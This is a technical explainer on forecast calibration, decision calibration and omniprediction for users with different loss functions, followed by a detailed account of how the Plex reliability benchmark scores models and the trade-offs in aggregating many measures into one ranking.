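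Swap regret measures how much a user could have gained by consistently replacing some actions with others, for example by answering in every case where they had deferred. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) cites an earlier result that a forecaster is perfectly calibrated if and only if no user who trusts the forecasts has any swap regret. The paper's algorithm keeps average swap regret over T forecasts to about log T/√T for every user at once, however many actions they have.

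### Decision calibration

Distribution calibration would serve every user of a model with many classes, but it needs too much data. The number of different forecasts a model can make may grow exponentially with the number of classes, and each forecast has to be checked against its own group of cases. Zhao and colleagues observe that most users choose between only a few actions. A hospital deciding whether to treat a lesion doesn't need to distinguish between forecasts that lead to the same choice.

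They define a model as decision calibrated for a set of loss functions if users can correctly predict their average costs from its forecasts. For every loss ℓ in the set, and every decision rule δ that would be optimal for some loss in the set,

E[ℓ(ŷ, δ(p(x)))] = E[ℓ(y, δ(p(x)))]

The left side uses hypothetical outcomes ŷ drawn from the model's probabilities, so the user can calculate it in advance. The right side uses the real outcomes. The condition guarantees that choosing the action with the lowest expected loss under the forecast does at least as well, on average, as any other rule in the set. It also guarantees that users know their average loss before any outcomes arrive, which is useful in a hospital that may never learn what happened to some patients.

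Older definitions of calibration are special cases of decision calibration. Confidence calibration is the same as decision calibration for users who follow Chow's rule, which means they either name a class or answer "I don't know" for a fixed loss. If a model has confidence calibration, both guarantees hold for these users. Distribution calibration is the same as decision calibration for every possible loss.

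For users with at most K actions, Zhao and colleagues show that the data needed grow only polynomially with K and the number of classes, C. Their algorithm starts from an existing model and searches for the division of its forecasts into K regions, one for each action, that gives the largest difference between predicted and actual class frequencies. It corrects the forecasts in each region by the average difference and repeats. It needs on the order of K/ε² rounds to reduce the calibration error to ε. The squared error of the forecasts doesn't increase, apart from sampling error.

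The researchers tested the method on photographs of skin lesions from seven categories, using a network with about 90% accuracy. For a hospital choosing whether to treat, the actual losses were generally much higher than the forecasts implied. After recalibration, the actual and predicted losses almost matched. To test a broad range of decisions, the researchers also drew 500 loss tables at random, each with three actions, though real losses are rarely random. The gap between predicted and actual loss again narrowed, but the actual loss fell only slightly, so the main benefit was knowing the loss in advance. The method also worked on ImageNet, though the gains were smaller with all 1,000 classes.

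Finding the worst region is difficult. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that no algorithm can achieve decision calibration in time polynomial in the number of classes, if a certain problem about random logical constraints is as hard as computer scientists assume. Zhao and colleagues use an approximate search, which worked in their experiments but may fail to find the worst region.

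*Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) gives another reason to act as if decision-calibrated forecasts were correct. This is the best policy even for a user who knows only that the forecasts pass the decision calibration tests and who prepares for the worst case consistent with that.

Decision calibration only covers losses that depend on the outcome and the action, not directly on the patient, and its guarantees concern averages over a population. These guarantees compare decisions based on the forecasts only with other ways of using the same forecasts. A forecast that always gives the base rate is also decision calibrated, which is why Zhao and colleagues track squared error as well.

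### Omnipredictors

Omniprediction adds a comparison with other models. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, consider a family L of loss functions and a class C of rival models. A model p is an omnipredictor if, for every loss ℓ in L, there is a function k_ℓ that converts its forecasts into actions such that

E[ℓ(y, k_ℓ(p(x)))] ≤ min over c in C of E[ℓ(y, c(x))] + ε

For each loss, the omnipredictor has to do almost as well as the comparison model that is best for that loss. The function k_ℓ turns the forecast into a decision without using any other data. In most cases, it chooses the decision that minimises expected loss under the forecast.

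The true probabilities always satisfy this definition, but learning them exactly is generally impossible. A simple model trained for one loss may work poorly for others. In one example from Gopalan and colleagues, each input has two measurements, x₁ and x₂, and the probability of a positive label is x₁/(x₁ + x₂). A user who needs a probability of at least 0.5 should draw the boundary at x₁ = x₂, while one who needs at least 0.8 should draw it at x₁ = 4x₂. These straight lines have different slopes, so moving the threshold of a single linear classifier can't turn one into the other.

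Gopalan and colleagues show that multicalibration is enough for omniprediction when the losses do not change too steeply and are convex (curving upwards, so that the loss from the average of two actions is never more than the average of their losses). Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration in 2018 as a fairness condition. It requires a model to be calibrated within many overlapping groups as well as overall. For omniprediction, the groups come from the rival models.

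Among inputs that receive the same forecast, say 0.3, a rival may take different actions. Because the loss is convex, the rival would do no worse if it could take its average action for the positive cases on all of them, and likewise for the negative cases. Multicalibration ensures that the rival's actions are almost uncorrelated with the outcome within this group, so the two averages are nearly equal. The rival therefore gains almost nothing over a single action for the whole group. The best single action is the one optimal for a probability of 0.3, which the omnipredictor's user already takes.

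This proof requires a convex loss, and Gopalan and colleagues give counterexamples for non-convex losses. Multicalibration also does not guarantee success against rivals that apply a cut-off to models in C. Later researchers relaxed these conditions. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) describes a result that covers non-convex losses and needs only ordinary calibration and multiaccuracy. Multiaccuracy means that a model's errors are almost uncorrelated with every function in a chosen set, such as the rivals' outputs.

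### Advances in 2025 and 2026

Early omnipredictors needed far more data than ordinary models. For a permitted error of ε, one method from 2023 required examples in proportion to 1/ε¹⁰, so halving the error multiplied the data by 1,024. Training for a single loss needs about 1/ε², so halving the error only quadruples the data. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim, 2025) almost closed this gap. It replaced full calibration with a weaker condition, proper calibration, which limits only the errors that affect some proper loss. For independent samples from a fixed population, the result covers all bounded convex and proper losses.

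Some omnipredictors make random choices when they forecast, so two patients with identical records could receive different probabilities. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) shows that this randomness is unnecessary. Its method produces a model that always gives the same forecast for the same input, using essentially no more data. *Panprediction* (2025) extends the goal from serving many losses to serving many groups of people at the same time.

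However, Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* that an omnipredictor can be wrong even about the overall frequency of an event. Suppose each person's outcome is certain and half the outcomes are positive, but the pattern is too complicated for any rival in C to detect. Forecasting 0.5 for everyone then does about as well as any rival. Raising the forecast to 1 for only the positive cases moves it closer to the truth, so the model is still an omnipredictor. But its average forecast is now 0.75, although only half the outcomes are positive.

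Users of this model would still make decisions about as good as the best rival's, or better. But a hospital that used the forecasts to plan its beds would expect 75 cases for every 50 that occurred. Casacuberta and colleagues show that a stronger guarantee, loss outcome indistinguishability, rules out this kind of error. It requires a user's advantage over each rival to be about the same whether the outcomes are real or simulated from the forecasts. Under mild conditions, this implies a form of both calibration and multiaccuracy.

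When T forecasts are made in sequence, some users can achieve regret much lower than √T by running their own algorithm. *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (2026) examines whether one forecaster could give every user the best rate for that user's loss. Two months later, *Dirichlet Follow-the-Leader Closes the Gap in Simultaneous Multiclass U-Calibration* (2026) presented a forecaster for K outcomes whose expected regret is at most 4√(KT) for every bounded proper loss and grows only as log T for smooth ones. With three outcomes and 10,000 forecasts, the 4√(KT) bound is about 0.07 per forecast.

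These forecasters compete only with the base rate. In *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond*, Liu, Luo and Ratliff (2026) consider forecasters who see some information about each case and must compete with models that use it. They prove that no such forecaster can succeed for every bounded proper loss, even against just two models, f₁(x) = x and f₂(x) = x + 1/4. For any forecaster, some sequence of T cases and some bounded proper loss give an expected regret of at least T/12, so the expected regret per case stays at or above 1/12 however many cases there are.

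When cases can arrive in a hostile sequence, no forecaster can guarantee low regret for every proper loss at once. A proper loss can jump at any threshold, as a user's costs do when a slightly different forecast changes the action, and once the outcomes are known, some threshold always makes one of the rival forecasters look perfect. Regret of about √T over T cases is still achievable for any finite list of bounded losses, so a service can use one forecast for all its users if it knows which deferral costs they might have. For log loss and squared error, regret need not grow with T at all. The impossibility doesn't contradict Okoroafor and colleagues' result, which is for independent samples.

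### Unknown classes, changed data and two kinds of doubt

All these results assume that the list of possible answers is complete. A skin lesion model with seven categories has to divide a total probability of one among them, even when the lesion belongs to an eighth. Minimising expected loss cannot then lead to the right response, because the sum has no term for "none of these". A developer could add an "unknown" class with its own row in the loss table, but the model would also need a probability for that class, and the training data contain no examples of it.

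Using one minus the largest probability as a score for unfamiliarity is therefore a heuristic. It works if unfamiliar inputs happen to produce spread-out probabilities, which only experiments can establish. It also gives a high score to a familiar kind of lesion that could be either of two known diseases.

Calibration, decision calibration and omniprediction usually hold on average over one population, so they can fail when the population changes. Suppose a model is 80% confident about a group of patients, half of them young and half old, and is right for 95% of the young patients and 65% of the old ones. It is calibrated on this group because it is right for 80% of the patients overall. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and deferring has a loss of 0.25, the model should answer when its confidence is above 0.75, so it should answer here. In a clinic that treats only old patients, answering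 would have an average loss of 0.35, so the model should defer. Multicalibration would have prevented this if the developer had included age among the groups, but it gives no guarantee for groups the developer didn't think to include.

U-calibration is an exception because its guarantee holds for any sequence of outcomes, even when the world changes. But the forecaster has to learn each outcome before making the next forecast. A hospital that receives final diagnoses months later, or never, can't use the guarantee in this form.

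Choosing which examples to label raises a further difficulty, because a single forecast does not distinguish between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data, for example when labels are uncertain. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more training examples can reduce it.

A forecast for a single outcome may not be enough for decisions that depend on several outcomes. Suppose one coin is fair and another is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. The right probability of heads on the next toss is 0.5 for either coin, so any bet on that toss has the same expected value with both. But one toss of the second coin shows how all its later tosses will land, while a toss of the fair coin gives no information about later ones. This difference appears only in forecasts about several tosses together. The probability of two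 heads in a row is 0.25 for the fair coin and 0.5 for the other.

Plex's score for active learning, the gap between the two largest probabilities, is zero for both coins, so it would rank them equally, although only one is worth tossing. An ensemble can help to separate them. If every member gives the fair coin a probability of 0.5, their agreement suggests that the doubt is aleatoric. If half the members give the other coin a probability of 0 and half give it 1, their disagreement suggests that it is epistemic. Entropy H, a measure of uncertainty in bits, expresses this as a sum:

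H(average forecast) = average H(each member's forecast) + disagreement

Both coins have 1 bit of total uncertainty, but the fair coin's comes entirely from the randomness of the toss, while the other coin's comes entirely from disagreement among the ensemble members. This split is only as reliable as the ensemble, because members that have all learned the same mistake will agree with one another. The average forecast alone is not enough to recover the split.

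## How general reliability is tested and scored

Only experiments can show whether a real model's forecasts are good enough for many decisions. In the test suite that Tran and colleagues published in 2022, researchers evaluate each fine-tuned model on held-out examples from its own dataset and on related shifted datasets. For a model fine-tuned on ImageNet, the additional datasets are seven with covariate shift, one of photographs of unfamiliar scenes, and one that records human disagreement. The model's weights stay the same throughout.

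Eleven of the 14 fine-tuning datasets contain images. Four of these are ImageNet, the retina scans, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small web photographs with 10 and 100 categories. The other seven cover subjects such as birds, textures and bowel cancer tissue. The three text datasets are the new dataset NaLUE, MNLI, and a collection of toxic and acceptable comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Each dataset has between 1,880 and about 1.2 million training examples.

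The suite has ten types of task:

| Area | Task type | What the model receives | What researchers compute | A good result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Calibration | Familiar and shifted inputs | Calibration error and calibration AUROC | Confidence matches accuracy, and mistakes have lower confidence |
| Uncertainty | Selective prediction | Inputs, with a limit on deferrals | Accuracy after deferral or rejection | A few deferrals remove many mistakes |
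| Uncertainty | Open set recognition | Inputs from familiar and unfamiliar classes | AUROC | Unfamiliar inputs have higher uncertainty |
| Uncertainty | Label uncertainty | Images that several people have labelled | KL divergence | Probabilities match the split in human answers |
| Robust generalisation | In-distribution generalisation | New inputs from the training source | Accuracy, log loss and Brier score | Accurate answers with good probabilities |
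| Robust generalisation | Covariate shift | Changed inputs from the same classes | The same measures | Performance stays high |
| Robust generalisation | Subpopulation shift | Inputs from particular groups | Mainly accuracy within groups | No group does badly |
| Adaptation | Active learning | Unlabelled images and a labelling budget | Accuracy as labels accumulate | High accuracy from few labels |
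| Adaptation | Few-shot learning | 1, 5, 10 or 25 labelled images per class | Accuracy and log loss | Accurate answers after little training |
| Adaptation | Few-shot uncertainty | The same small training sets | Calibration and open set measures | Confidence remains a good guide after little training |

### Calibration and deferral

Suppose a model makes 20 predictions. It gives ten of them a confidence of 0.9 and gets seven right. It gives the other ten a confidence of 0.6 and gets six right. Its accuracy is 13 out of 20, or 65%.

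To find the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and take a weighted average of the gaps:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here N is the total number of predictions and n_b is the number in bin b. The gap in this example is 0.2 for the more confident predictions and zero for the others, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. A perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of zero.

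Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on the bins, because overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out within a wide one. If the model had got eight of its less confident predictions right, two bins would give an ECE of 0.20, but a single bin would give zero because average confidence and accuracy would both be 0.75.

ECE is also misleading when one answer is much more common than the others, because a model that always makes the same forecast can score well. Only about 10% of the Wikipedia comments are toxic, so Tran and colleagues left the toxicity datasets out of their ECE results.

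Calibration AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. It depends only on the order of the confidence values. Chance gives 0.5, and the score is 1 when every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

The 13 right and seven wrong answers in the example form 91 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 28 pairs and the same confidence in 45. Ties count as half, so calibration AUROC is (28 + 22.5)/91, or about 0.55. If developers changed every confidence of 0.9 to 0.7, the ECE would fall to zero but calibration AUROC would remain 0.55. The model's confidence would then match its accuracy but still be a poor guide to which answers were wrong.

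For selective prediction, oracle collaborative accuracy measures how well a model and an expert would do together. The measure comes from research on comment moderation. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) evaluated systems in which a model sent between 0.1% and 20% of its cases to a human moderator. In the calculation, an "oracle" that is always right takes the expert's place. If the model defers its D least confident predictions out of N,

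Oracle collaborative accuracy = (right answers among the N − D it keeps + D) / N

Suppose the model in the example may defer two of its 20 predictions to the oracle. It picks two with a confidence of 0.6, one of which is wrong. The model keeps 12 right answers and the oracle supplies two more, which raises accuracy from 65% to 70% (14 out of 20).

The accuracy–rejection curve leaves rejected predictions out of the calculation instead of correcting them. For a rejection rate τ,

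A(τ) = right answers among predictions kept / number of predictions kept

Rejecting the same two predictions leaves 12 right answers out of 18, or 67%. Rejecting all ten of the less confident predictions gives 70%, while sending them to the oracle would give 85%. The oracle measure therefore suits services where an expert resolves every difficult case, while the rejection measure suits those where people need to know how far they can trust the answers the model still gives.

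Researchers summarise the curve by the area under it, ∫ A(τ) dτ. A good curve rises as τ increases. If it dips, the model is rejecting right answers while keeping wrong answers it is more confident in.

Both measures have limits as guides to real use. Doctors make mistakes, so a score that assumes a perfect oracle is an upper limit on what a hospital could achieve. If a model may defer only 0.5% of its predictions, deferral can raise accuracy by at most half a percentage point, so the result mostly reflects how accurate the model already was. Tran and colleagues used that budget in their main collaborative results for images, though with AUROC in place of accuracy, and they also tried budgets of up to 5%. Their area for the retina scans covers referral rates from 0% to 99%, most of which would send a clinic's specialists more scans than they could review.

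The retina tests also involved a little per-task tuning. Tran and colleagues fine-tuned models with different hyperparameters and chose among them by the area under the accuracy–rejection curve on familiar scans. They did not use shifted data to choose, but their method favoured models good at one of the decisions being tested.

### Unfamiliar inputs and disputed labels

In open set recognition, researchers mix m familiar inputs with n unfamiliar ones and calculate an uncertainty score u for each, usually one minus the largest probability. They then compare every familiar input i with every unfamiliar input j:

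AUROC = (1/mn) Σ_i Σ_j [1(u_j > u_i) + ½ · 1(u_j = u_i)]

The expression 1(...) is one when the condition in parentheses holds and zero otherwise. Suppose three familiar images have scores of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40, and two unfamiliar ones have scores of 0.30 and 0.60. The unfamiliar image has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 0.83.

Photographs of house numbers look nothing like the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, so Tran and colleagues call telling them apart a "far" test. "Near" tests, such as separating CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 or ImageNet's objects from the scenes in Places365, are much harder. The researchers never fine-tune on the unfamiliar examples. Similar images may still have appeared in the pretraining data, so "unfamiliar" here means only that the class was absent from the fine-tuning data.

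AUROC does not depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are, so a model with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms when such inputs are rare. Suppose ten of 1,000 scans show an unfamiliar disease, and a threshold flags nine of them along with a tenth of the other 990. Doctors would receive 108 flagged scans, and 99 would be false alarms. The area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) is more sensitive to this problem, because precision is the share of flagged inputs that are unfamiliar. On the harder of two open set tests with NaLUE, a T5 model without Plex's additions had an AUROC of 0.877 but an AUPRC of only 0.535.

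NaLUE, short for Natural Language Understanding Uncertainty Evaluation, is a dataset for testing uncertainty in requests to chatbots. Earlier research had no large dataset of this kind. Tran and colleagues made NaLUE by combining and relabelling three existing collections. It has more than 50,000 requests, divided into 18 broad services, 77 domains and about 260 intents. A model has to give each request one label of each kind. For "I want to order dinner using Uber Eats", the right answer is food delivery, Uber and order.

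Because the answer has three parts, it can show uncertainty about only some of them. A chatbot might handle many banking requests but be unable to carry out a particular one. The service and domain would then be familiar, and only the intent would be new. For the open set tests, the researchers calculate the entropy of the model's probabilities for each label, given the labels before it, and average the three results. This score differs from the one for images, but it also comes directly from the model's probabilities and needs no extra training.

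NaLUE comes with three shifted datasets. One has requests from 28 rare intents and tests subpopulation shift. Another has requests that share no service, domain or intent with the training data. The hardest uses the 20% of intents in each known domain that the researchers held back from training, so an unfamiliar request can closely resemble a familiar one.

For label uncertainty, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the model's probabilities are from the split in human answers:

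KL = (1/N) Σ_n Σ_y p_human(y|x_n) · log [p_human(y|x_n) / p_model(y|x_n)]

The result is zero only if the two sets of probabilities match for every image. Suppose 60% of people call a blurred animal a wolf and 40% call it a dog. A model that gives these answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 scores zero. One that gives them 0.95 and 0.05 scores about 0.56, although both models would get the same score on an ordinary accuracy test.

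An existing dataset, CIFAR-10H, averages more than 50 human labels per image. But the best models already exceeded 99% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which left few difficult images for comparing them. Tran and colleagues therefore built a larger dataset, ImageNet ReaL-H. They took the individual answers from an earlier project that had asked people to relabel ImageNet's test images, and converted them into probabilities.

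For many images, the probabilities in ImageNet ReaL-H are based on the assumption that everyone would agree with the original label. The earlier project did not ask people to label these images because a group of machine learning models had all agreed with it. For these images, KL divergence is the same as ordinary log loss and rewards full confidence in the original label. This is reasonable for a clear photograph of a zebra, but people may disagree about an image even when models trained on similar data all give the same answer.

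### Changed data and small training sets

The tests of robust generalisation use more familiar measures. For ImageNet, the shifted images include corrupted photographs, artistic versions of the same objects, and a new test set that other researchers collected by following ImageNet's original procedure. Two datasets use neighbouring video frames, where a slight movement should not change the answer. For text, a model trained on Wikipedia discussions has to classify comments from about 50 English-language news sites.

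These tests measure how well a model performs after a shift, not how much performance it has lost. A model whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85% therefore scores better than one that stays at 80%. Most users would prefer the first model, but an owner who has tested it only on familiar data may overestimate its accuracy after a shift.

To test subpopulation shift in images, Tran and colleagues use versions of CIFAR in which images with similar content form small groups, some of which are absent from training. Their main comparison uses accuracy at the 25th percentile of groups, so a model does worse on about a quarter of them. With 30 groups, results on about seven could be very bad without affecting the figure. They also report the 5th percentile in a more detailed analysis. For text, they use HANS, rare NaLUE requests, and comments that mention identities such as a religion or sexual orientation,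 which a model may have learned to associate with toxicity.

In active learning, the model starts with an average of two labelled images per class and chooses more, up to 20 per class. For CIFAR-10, it starts with 20 images and adds five at a time until it has 200. After each addition, the researchers fine-tune the model again and measure its accuracy. They repeat the experiment with randomly chosen images. The difference between the two accuracy curves shows how much the model's choice of images helped, apart from the benefit of pretraining.

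The standard procedure for few-shot learning is to freeze the pretrained model and train only a simple classifier, logistic regression, on its internal representation of the images. This classifier produces probabilities, so the researchers can measure calibration as well as accuracy. They measure both on nine datasets and test few-shot open set recognition on two.

All the adaptation tests use images. Tran and colleagues did not evaluate T5-Plex in this area because nobody had yet studied adaptation for T5. The overall result for language therefore covers two of the three areas in their definition of reliability.

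### The reliability score and average rank

To compare models overall, Tran and colleagues combine these results into a reliability score between 0 and 100. The score is an unweighted average of 139 measures for vision or 54 for language. They also calculate separate averages for uncertainty, robust generalisation and adaptation.

The measures first need a common scale on which higher is better. Accuracy and AUROC need no change apart from conversion to a percentage, and calibration error becomes 100 minus ECE. For log loss, the researchers take zero as the best value and the loss from a uniform forecast as the worst. With K classes, this amounts to

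Rescaled log loss = 100 × (1 − log loss / log K)

With ten classes, for example, log K is 2.30, so a log loss of 0.23 becomes a score of 90. The scale treats log K, the log loss of a uniform forecast, as the maximum, but a model can do worse. If it gives the right answer a probability of only 0.001, its log loss on that example is 6.9, three times log K. A model that makes enough confident mistakes could therefore have a negative score.

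Equal weights also do not give every aspect of reliability equal influence. Calibration errors on familiar images were generally below 2.5%, so even a perfect model could gain only a couple of points on those measures. Accuracy on difficult shifted images leaves far more room for improvement. Accuracy, log loss and Brier score on one dataset often improve or worsen together, and including all three gives that dataset more weight than a single measure would.

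Average rank avoids the problem of different scales. Researchers rank the models on each measure, with 1 for the best, then average the ranks. Tran and colleagues use the reliability score to study how performance changes with model size, and use ranks over the same 139 and 54 measures to compare methods.

The two approaches can disagree. Suppose two models have these results:

| | Measure 1 | Measure 2 | Measure 3 | Mean score | Average rank |
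|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 99 | 60 | 60 | 73.0 | 1.67 |
| Model B | 70 | 62 | 62 | 64.7 | 1.33 |

Model A has the better mean because of its large lead on one measure. Model B has the better average rank because it wins on the other two, though by only two points each. The mean is the better guide if a one-point gain is equally valuable on every measure. But there is no obvious way to compare the value of a point of calibration error with that of a point of few-shot accuracy. Ranks avoid this comparison, but they treat a lead of 0.1 points the same as a lead of 29.

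*Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual practice of averaging scores across tasks as implicitly utilitarian, because the mean adds up gains and losses regardless of how they are distributed. The paper proposes ranking models with methods from social choice theory, the study of how groups can combine individual preferences into one decision.

### Diversity and stability

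Social choice theory also shows why no method of combining ranks is entirely satisfactory. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) treats tasks as voters and models as candidates, then applies Arrow's impossibility theorem, a 1950 result about voting systems.

When a benchmark uses only ranks and has at least three tasks and three models, Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no method of combining the task rankings into an overall ranking can always meet four conditions. No single task may determine the overall ranking regardless of the others. If every task ranks one model above another, the overall ranking must do so too. The order of two models must not depend on which other models are present. The method must also work for any combination of task rankings.

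Benchmarks that score each model by how often it beats the others break the third condition. In an example from Zhang and Hardt, three models compete on nine tasks:

- On four tasks, the order is A, B, C.
- On three tasks, the order is B, C, A.
- On two tasks, the order is C, A, B.

A and B each win ten pairwise comparisons, so they tie for first place. Then a fourth model, D, enters and finishes immediately behind B on every task. The order of A, B and C stays the same on every task, but B beats D nine times and A beats it only six times, so B now leads A overall.

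A mean score avoids this problem because adding a model doesn't change the other models' averages. But it is sensitive to how widely the scores on each task are spread. Zhang and Hardt measure this sensitivity by imagining that some of a task's correct labels are replaced with random ones. Random labels move every model's score towards chance, which narrows the gaps between models but keeps their order on that task. This has the same effect on the average as giving the task less weight. They search for the amounts of noise that change the overall ranking most, and define sensitivity as the share of model pairs whose order is reversed.

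They compare sensitivity with diversity, the extent to which tasks rank models differently. For n tasks and m models,

W = 1 − 12S / [n²(m³ − m)]

S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total rank over all the tasks and the average total. If two tasks rank three models identically, the totals are 2, 4 and 6, so S = 8 and W = 0. If the two tasks rank them in opposite orders, every total is 4, so S = 0 and W = 1.

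In the seven mean-score benchmarks that Zhang and Hardt studied, the more diverse benchmarks tended to be more sensitive, with a correlation of 0.96. GLUE had a diversity of 0.16, and the worst noise reversed the order of 11% of its model pairs. OpenLLM, a leaderboard that combines tests of common sense, mathematics and science, had a diversity of 0.82, and the order of 54% of its pairs could be reversed. The correlation was weaker, at 0.61, in 11 benchmarks that used ranks.

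These are worst cases, since the search could randomise 99% of a task's labels. That almost removes the task, and few people would call that an irrelevant change if the task measured something they cared about. When the search had to leave at least half of every task's labels intact, it could still reverse the order of 13% of OpenLLM's pairs.

The Plex suite was not among the 18 benchmarks, but the trade-off is a problem for any test of general reliability. Such a suite needs tasks that can expose different weaknesses, but the more the best model varies from task to task, the more the overall ranking depends on the tasks' weights. Some of that dependence is legitimate, because a hospital may care most about deferral and a chatbot company about unfamiliar requests, so they could reasonably rank the same models differently. An unweighted average gives both the same ranking. This is less of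 a problem if one model leads on nearly every task, because almost any choice of weights then puts it first.

Arrow's theorem may also be less of an obstacle for real benchmarks than it appears, because it requires a method to handle every possible combination of rankings. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) looks for patterns that make a consistent ranking possible. One is single-peakedness, which means that the models can be arranged in a line so that each measure ranks one model highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. For example, if the measures are accuracy and speed, the line might run from small, fast models to large, accurate ones. When this pattern holds, simple majority voting among the measures gives a ranking without contradictions.

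Gordienko and colleagues tested the idea on results for language models in 57 academic subjects. In 51 subjects, they found contradictions in which, on most measures, one model beat a second, the second beat a third, and the third beat the first. In 44 subjects, adding one model could reverse the order of two others by average rank. But single-peakedness held in every subject for 1,426 (41%) of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they examined. Researchers could check a reliability suite in the same way before publishing a single ranking. However, these results concern measures such as accuracy, response time and length, which may trade off more neatly than the measures in the Plex suite.

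### When one weak area is enough to cause failure

An average could be a poor measure of reliability even if it were perfectly stable. Suppose the three scores for models A and B measure accuracy, deferral and detection of unfamiliar diseases, and a screening service needs at least 61 on each. Only model B meets this requirement. Model A has the higher mean, but its accuracy score of 99 does not help patients whose unfamiliar diseases it misses.

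The Plex paper's definition of reliability requires a model to do well in all three areas at once, but the reliability score lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. The separate averages for each area help, but they can hide a weak task in the same way. A minimum score would fit the definition more closely, but it would not reflect improvements on any measure except the worst. With 139 measures, the worst one might be lowest because of chance or an unusually hard dataset. The average is often more informative for researchers who want to know whether a new method generally helps.

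Work on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as editing files, has moved towards keeping some measures separate. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, group 12 measures into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Their overall score is the average of only the first three:

R = (R_consistency + R_robustness + R_predictability) / 3

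They treat safety as a hard constraint, because an agent that causes a catastrophe 1% of the time could still have an excellent average. They also advise users to look at the individual measures and change the weights where necessary.

Their robustness measures also differ from those in the Plex suite. Each is the accuracy after a change divided by the accuracy before it, capped at 1. The model that falls from 95% to 85% would score 0.89, and the one that stays at 80% would score 1. This separates reliability from general ability, but a system that was equally bad before and after the change would also score 1, so the score needs to appear alongside accuracy.

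The review *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability to the qualities that researchers should assess in systems that take actions or retain memory. It also warns that rankings of agents vary with the sample of tasks, their difficulty and the choice of judge. Adding more measures would not solve that problem, and averaging more scores together makes a failure on any one measure harder to see.

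The working draft *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the single score with a profile for each agent that a bank or other financial company uses. The profile states how independently the agent may act, where it may operate, which actions it may take and what controls limit it. It also records the evidence for these claims and sets minimum levels of performance, called floors. An agent that fails a safety floor cannot receive a profile, however good its average performance.

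A profile has an expiry date, but it can become invalid sooner if, for example, the model is updated or a tool is added. It separates a company's claims from tests run in the company's systems and tests run by an independent assessor. A bank would need all this information before letting an agent handle customers' money, and an average of benchmark scores doesn't include any of it.

This approach is less general because Hsu and colleagues attach each profile to one installation. They do so because the same model can be harmless with read-only access and dangerous with permission to make payments. Floors, or minimum scores, are easiest to justify when the consequences of failure are known, as they are for a single installation. The developers of a model for many users would have to choose floors without knowing what each user could tolerate. They could instead publish the score on each measure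 separately and let each hospital or bank apply its own floors.

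## Design choices that avoid redesign for each task

Plex combines a large pretrained model with an efficient form of ensemble and a modified final layer. All three ideas existed before 2022, and some of Plex's developers had helped to invent them. The Plex study added a test of how they work together. Each changes the model's predictive distribution, so it can improve every decision based on that distribution.

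### Pretraining and model size

The case for pretraining as a general way to improve reliability goes back at least to 2019, when Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika reported in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* that it brought large gains on problems other than accuracy on ordinary test images. The year before, Kaiming He and colleagues had argued that pretraining on ImageNet only helped image models learn faster, since models trained from scratch could become just as accurate if they trained for long enough. Hendrycks and colleagues accepted that ordinary test accuracy might barely change. They pretrained networks on shrunken ImageNet photographs, fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and compared them with networks trained only on CIFAR.

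| Measure | CIFAR-10, from scratch | CIFAR-10, pretrained | CIFAR-100, from scratch | CIFAR-100, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (root mean square) | 6.4% | 2.9% | 13.3% | 3.6% |
| AUROC for unfamiliar inputs | 91.5% | 94.5% | 69.4% | 83.1% |
| Average error with corrupted training labels | 28.7% | 15.9% | 55.4% | 39.1% |
| Error with very unequal class sizes | 23.7% | 8.0% | 69.7% | 37.8% |

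Other researchers had designed separate methods for several of these problems, and some of those methods stopped helping once the network was pretrained. One method, Forward, estimates how often each label has been swapped for another and corrects for this in training. On CIFAR-100 with corrupted labels, it lowered the error from 55.4% to 52.6% in a network without pretraining, but raised it from 39.1% to 42.8% in a pretrained one.

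CIFAR and ImageNet share many categories, so pretraining might help only because the networks have already seen the relevant ones. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this by removing 153 related classes from the pretraining data. The error on CIFAR-10 with corrupted labels was 14.5%, no worse than with those classes included.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tested models on images that an attacker had altered slightly to cause mistakes. Pretraining raised accuracy on altered CIFAR-10 images from 45.8% to 57.4%, but only when the pretraining images had been altered in a similar way. This result is weaker evidence for a general method because the pretraining was designed for a particular problem.

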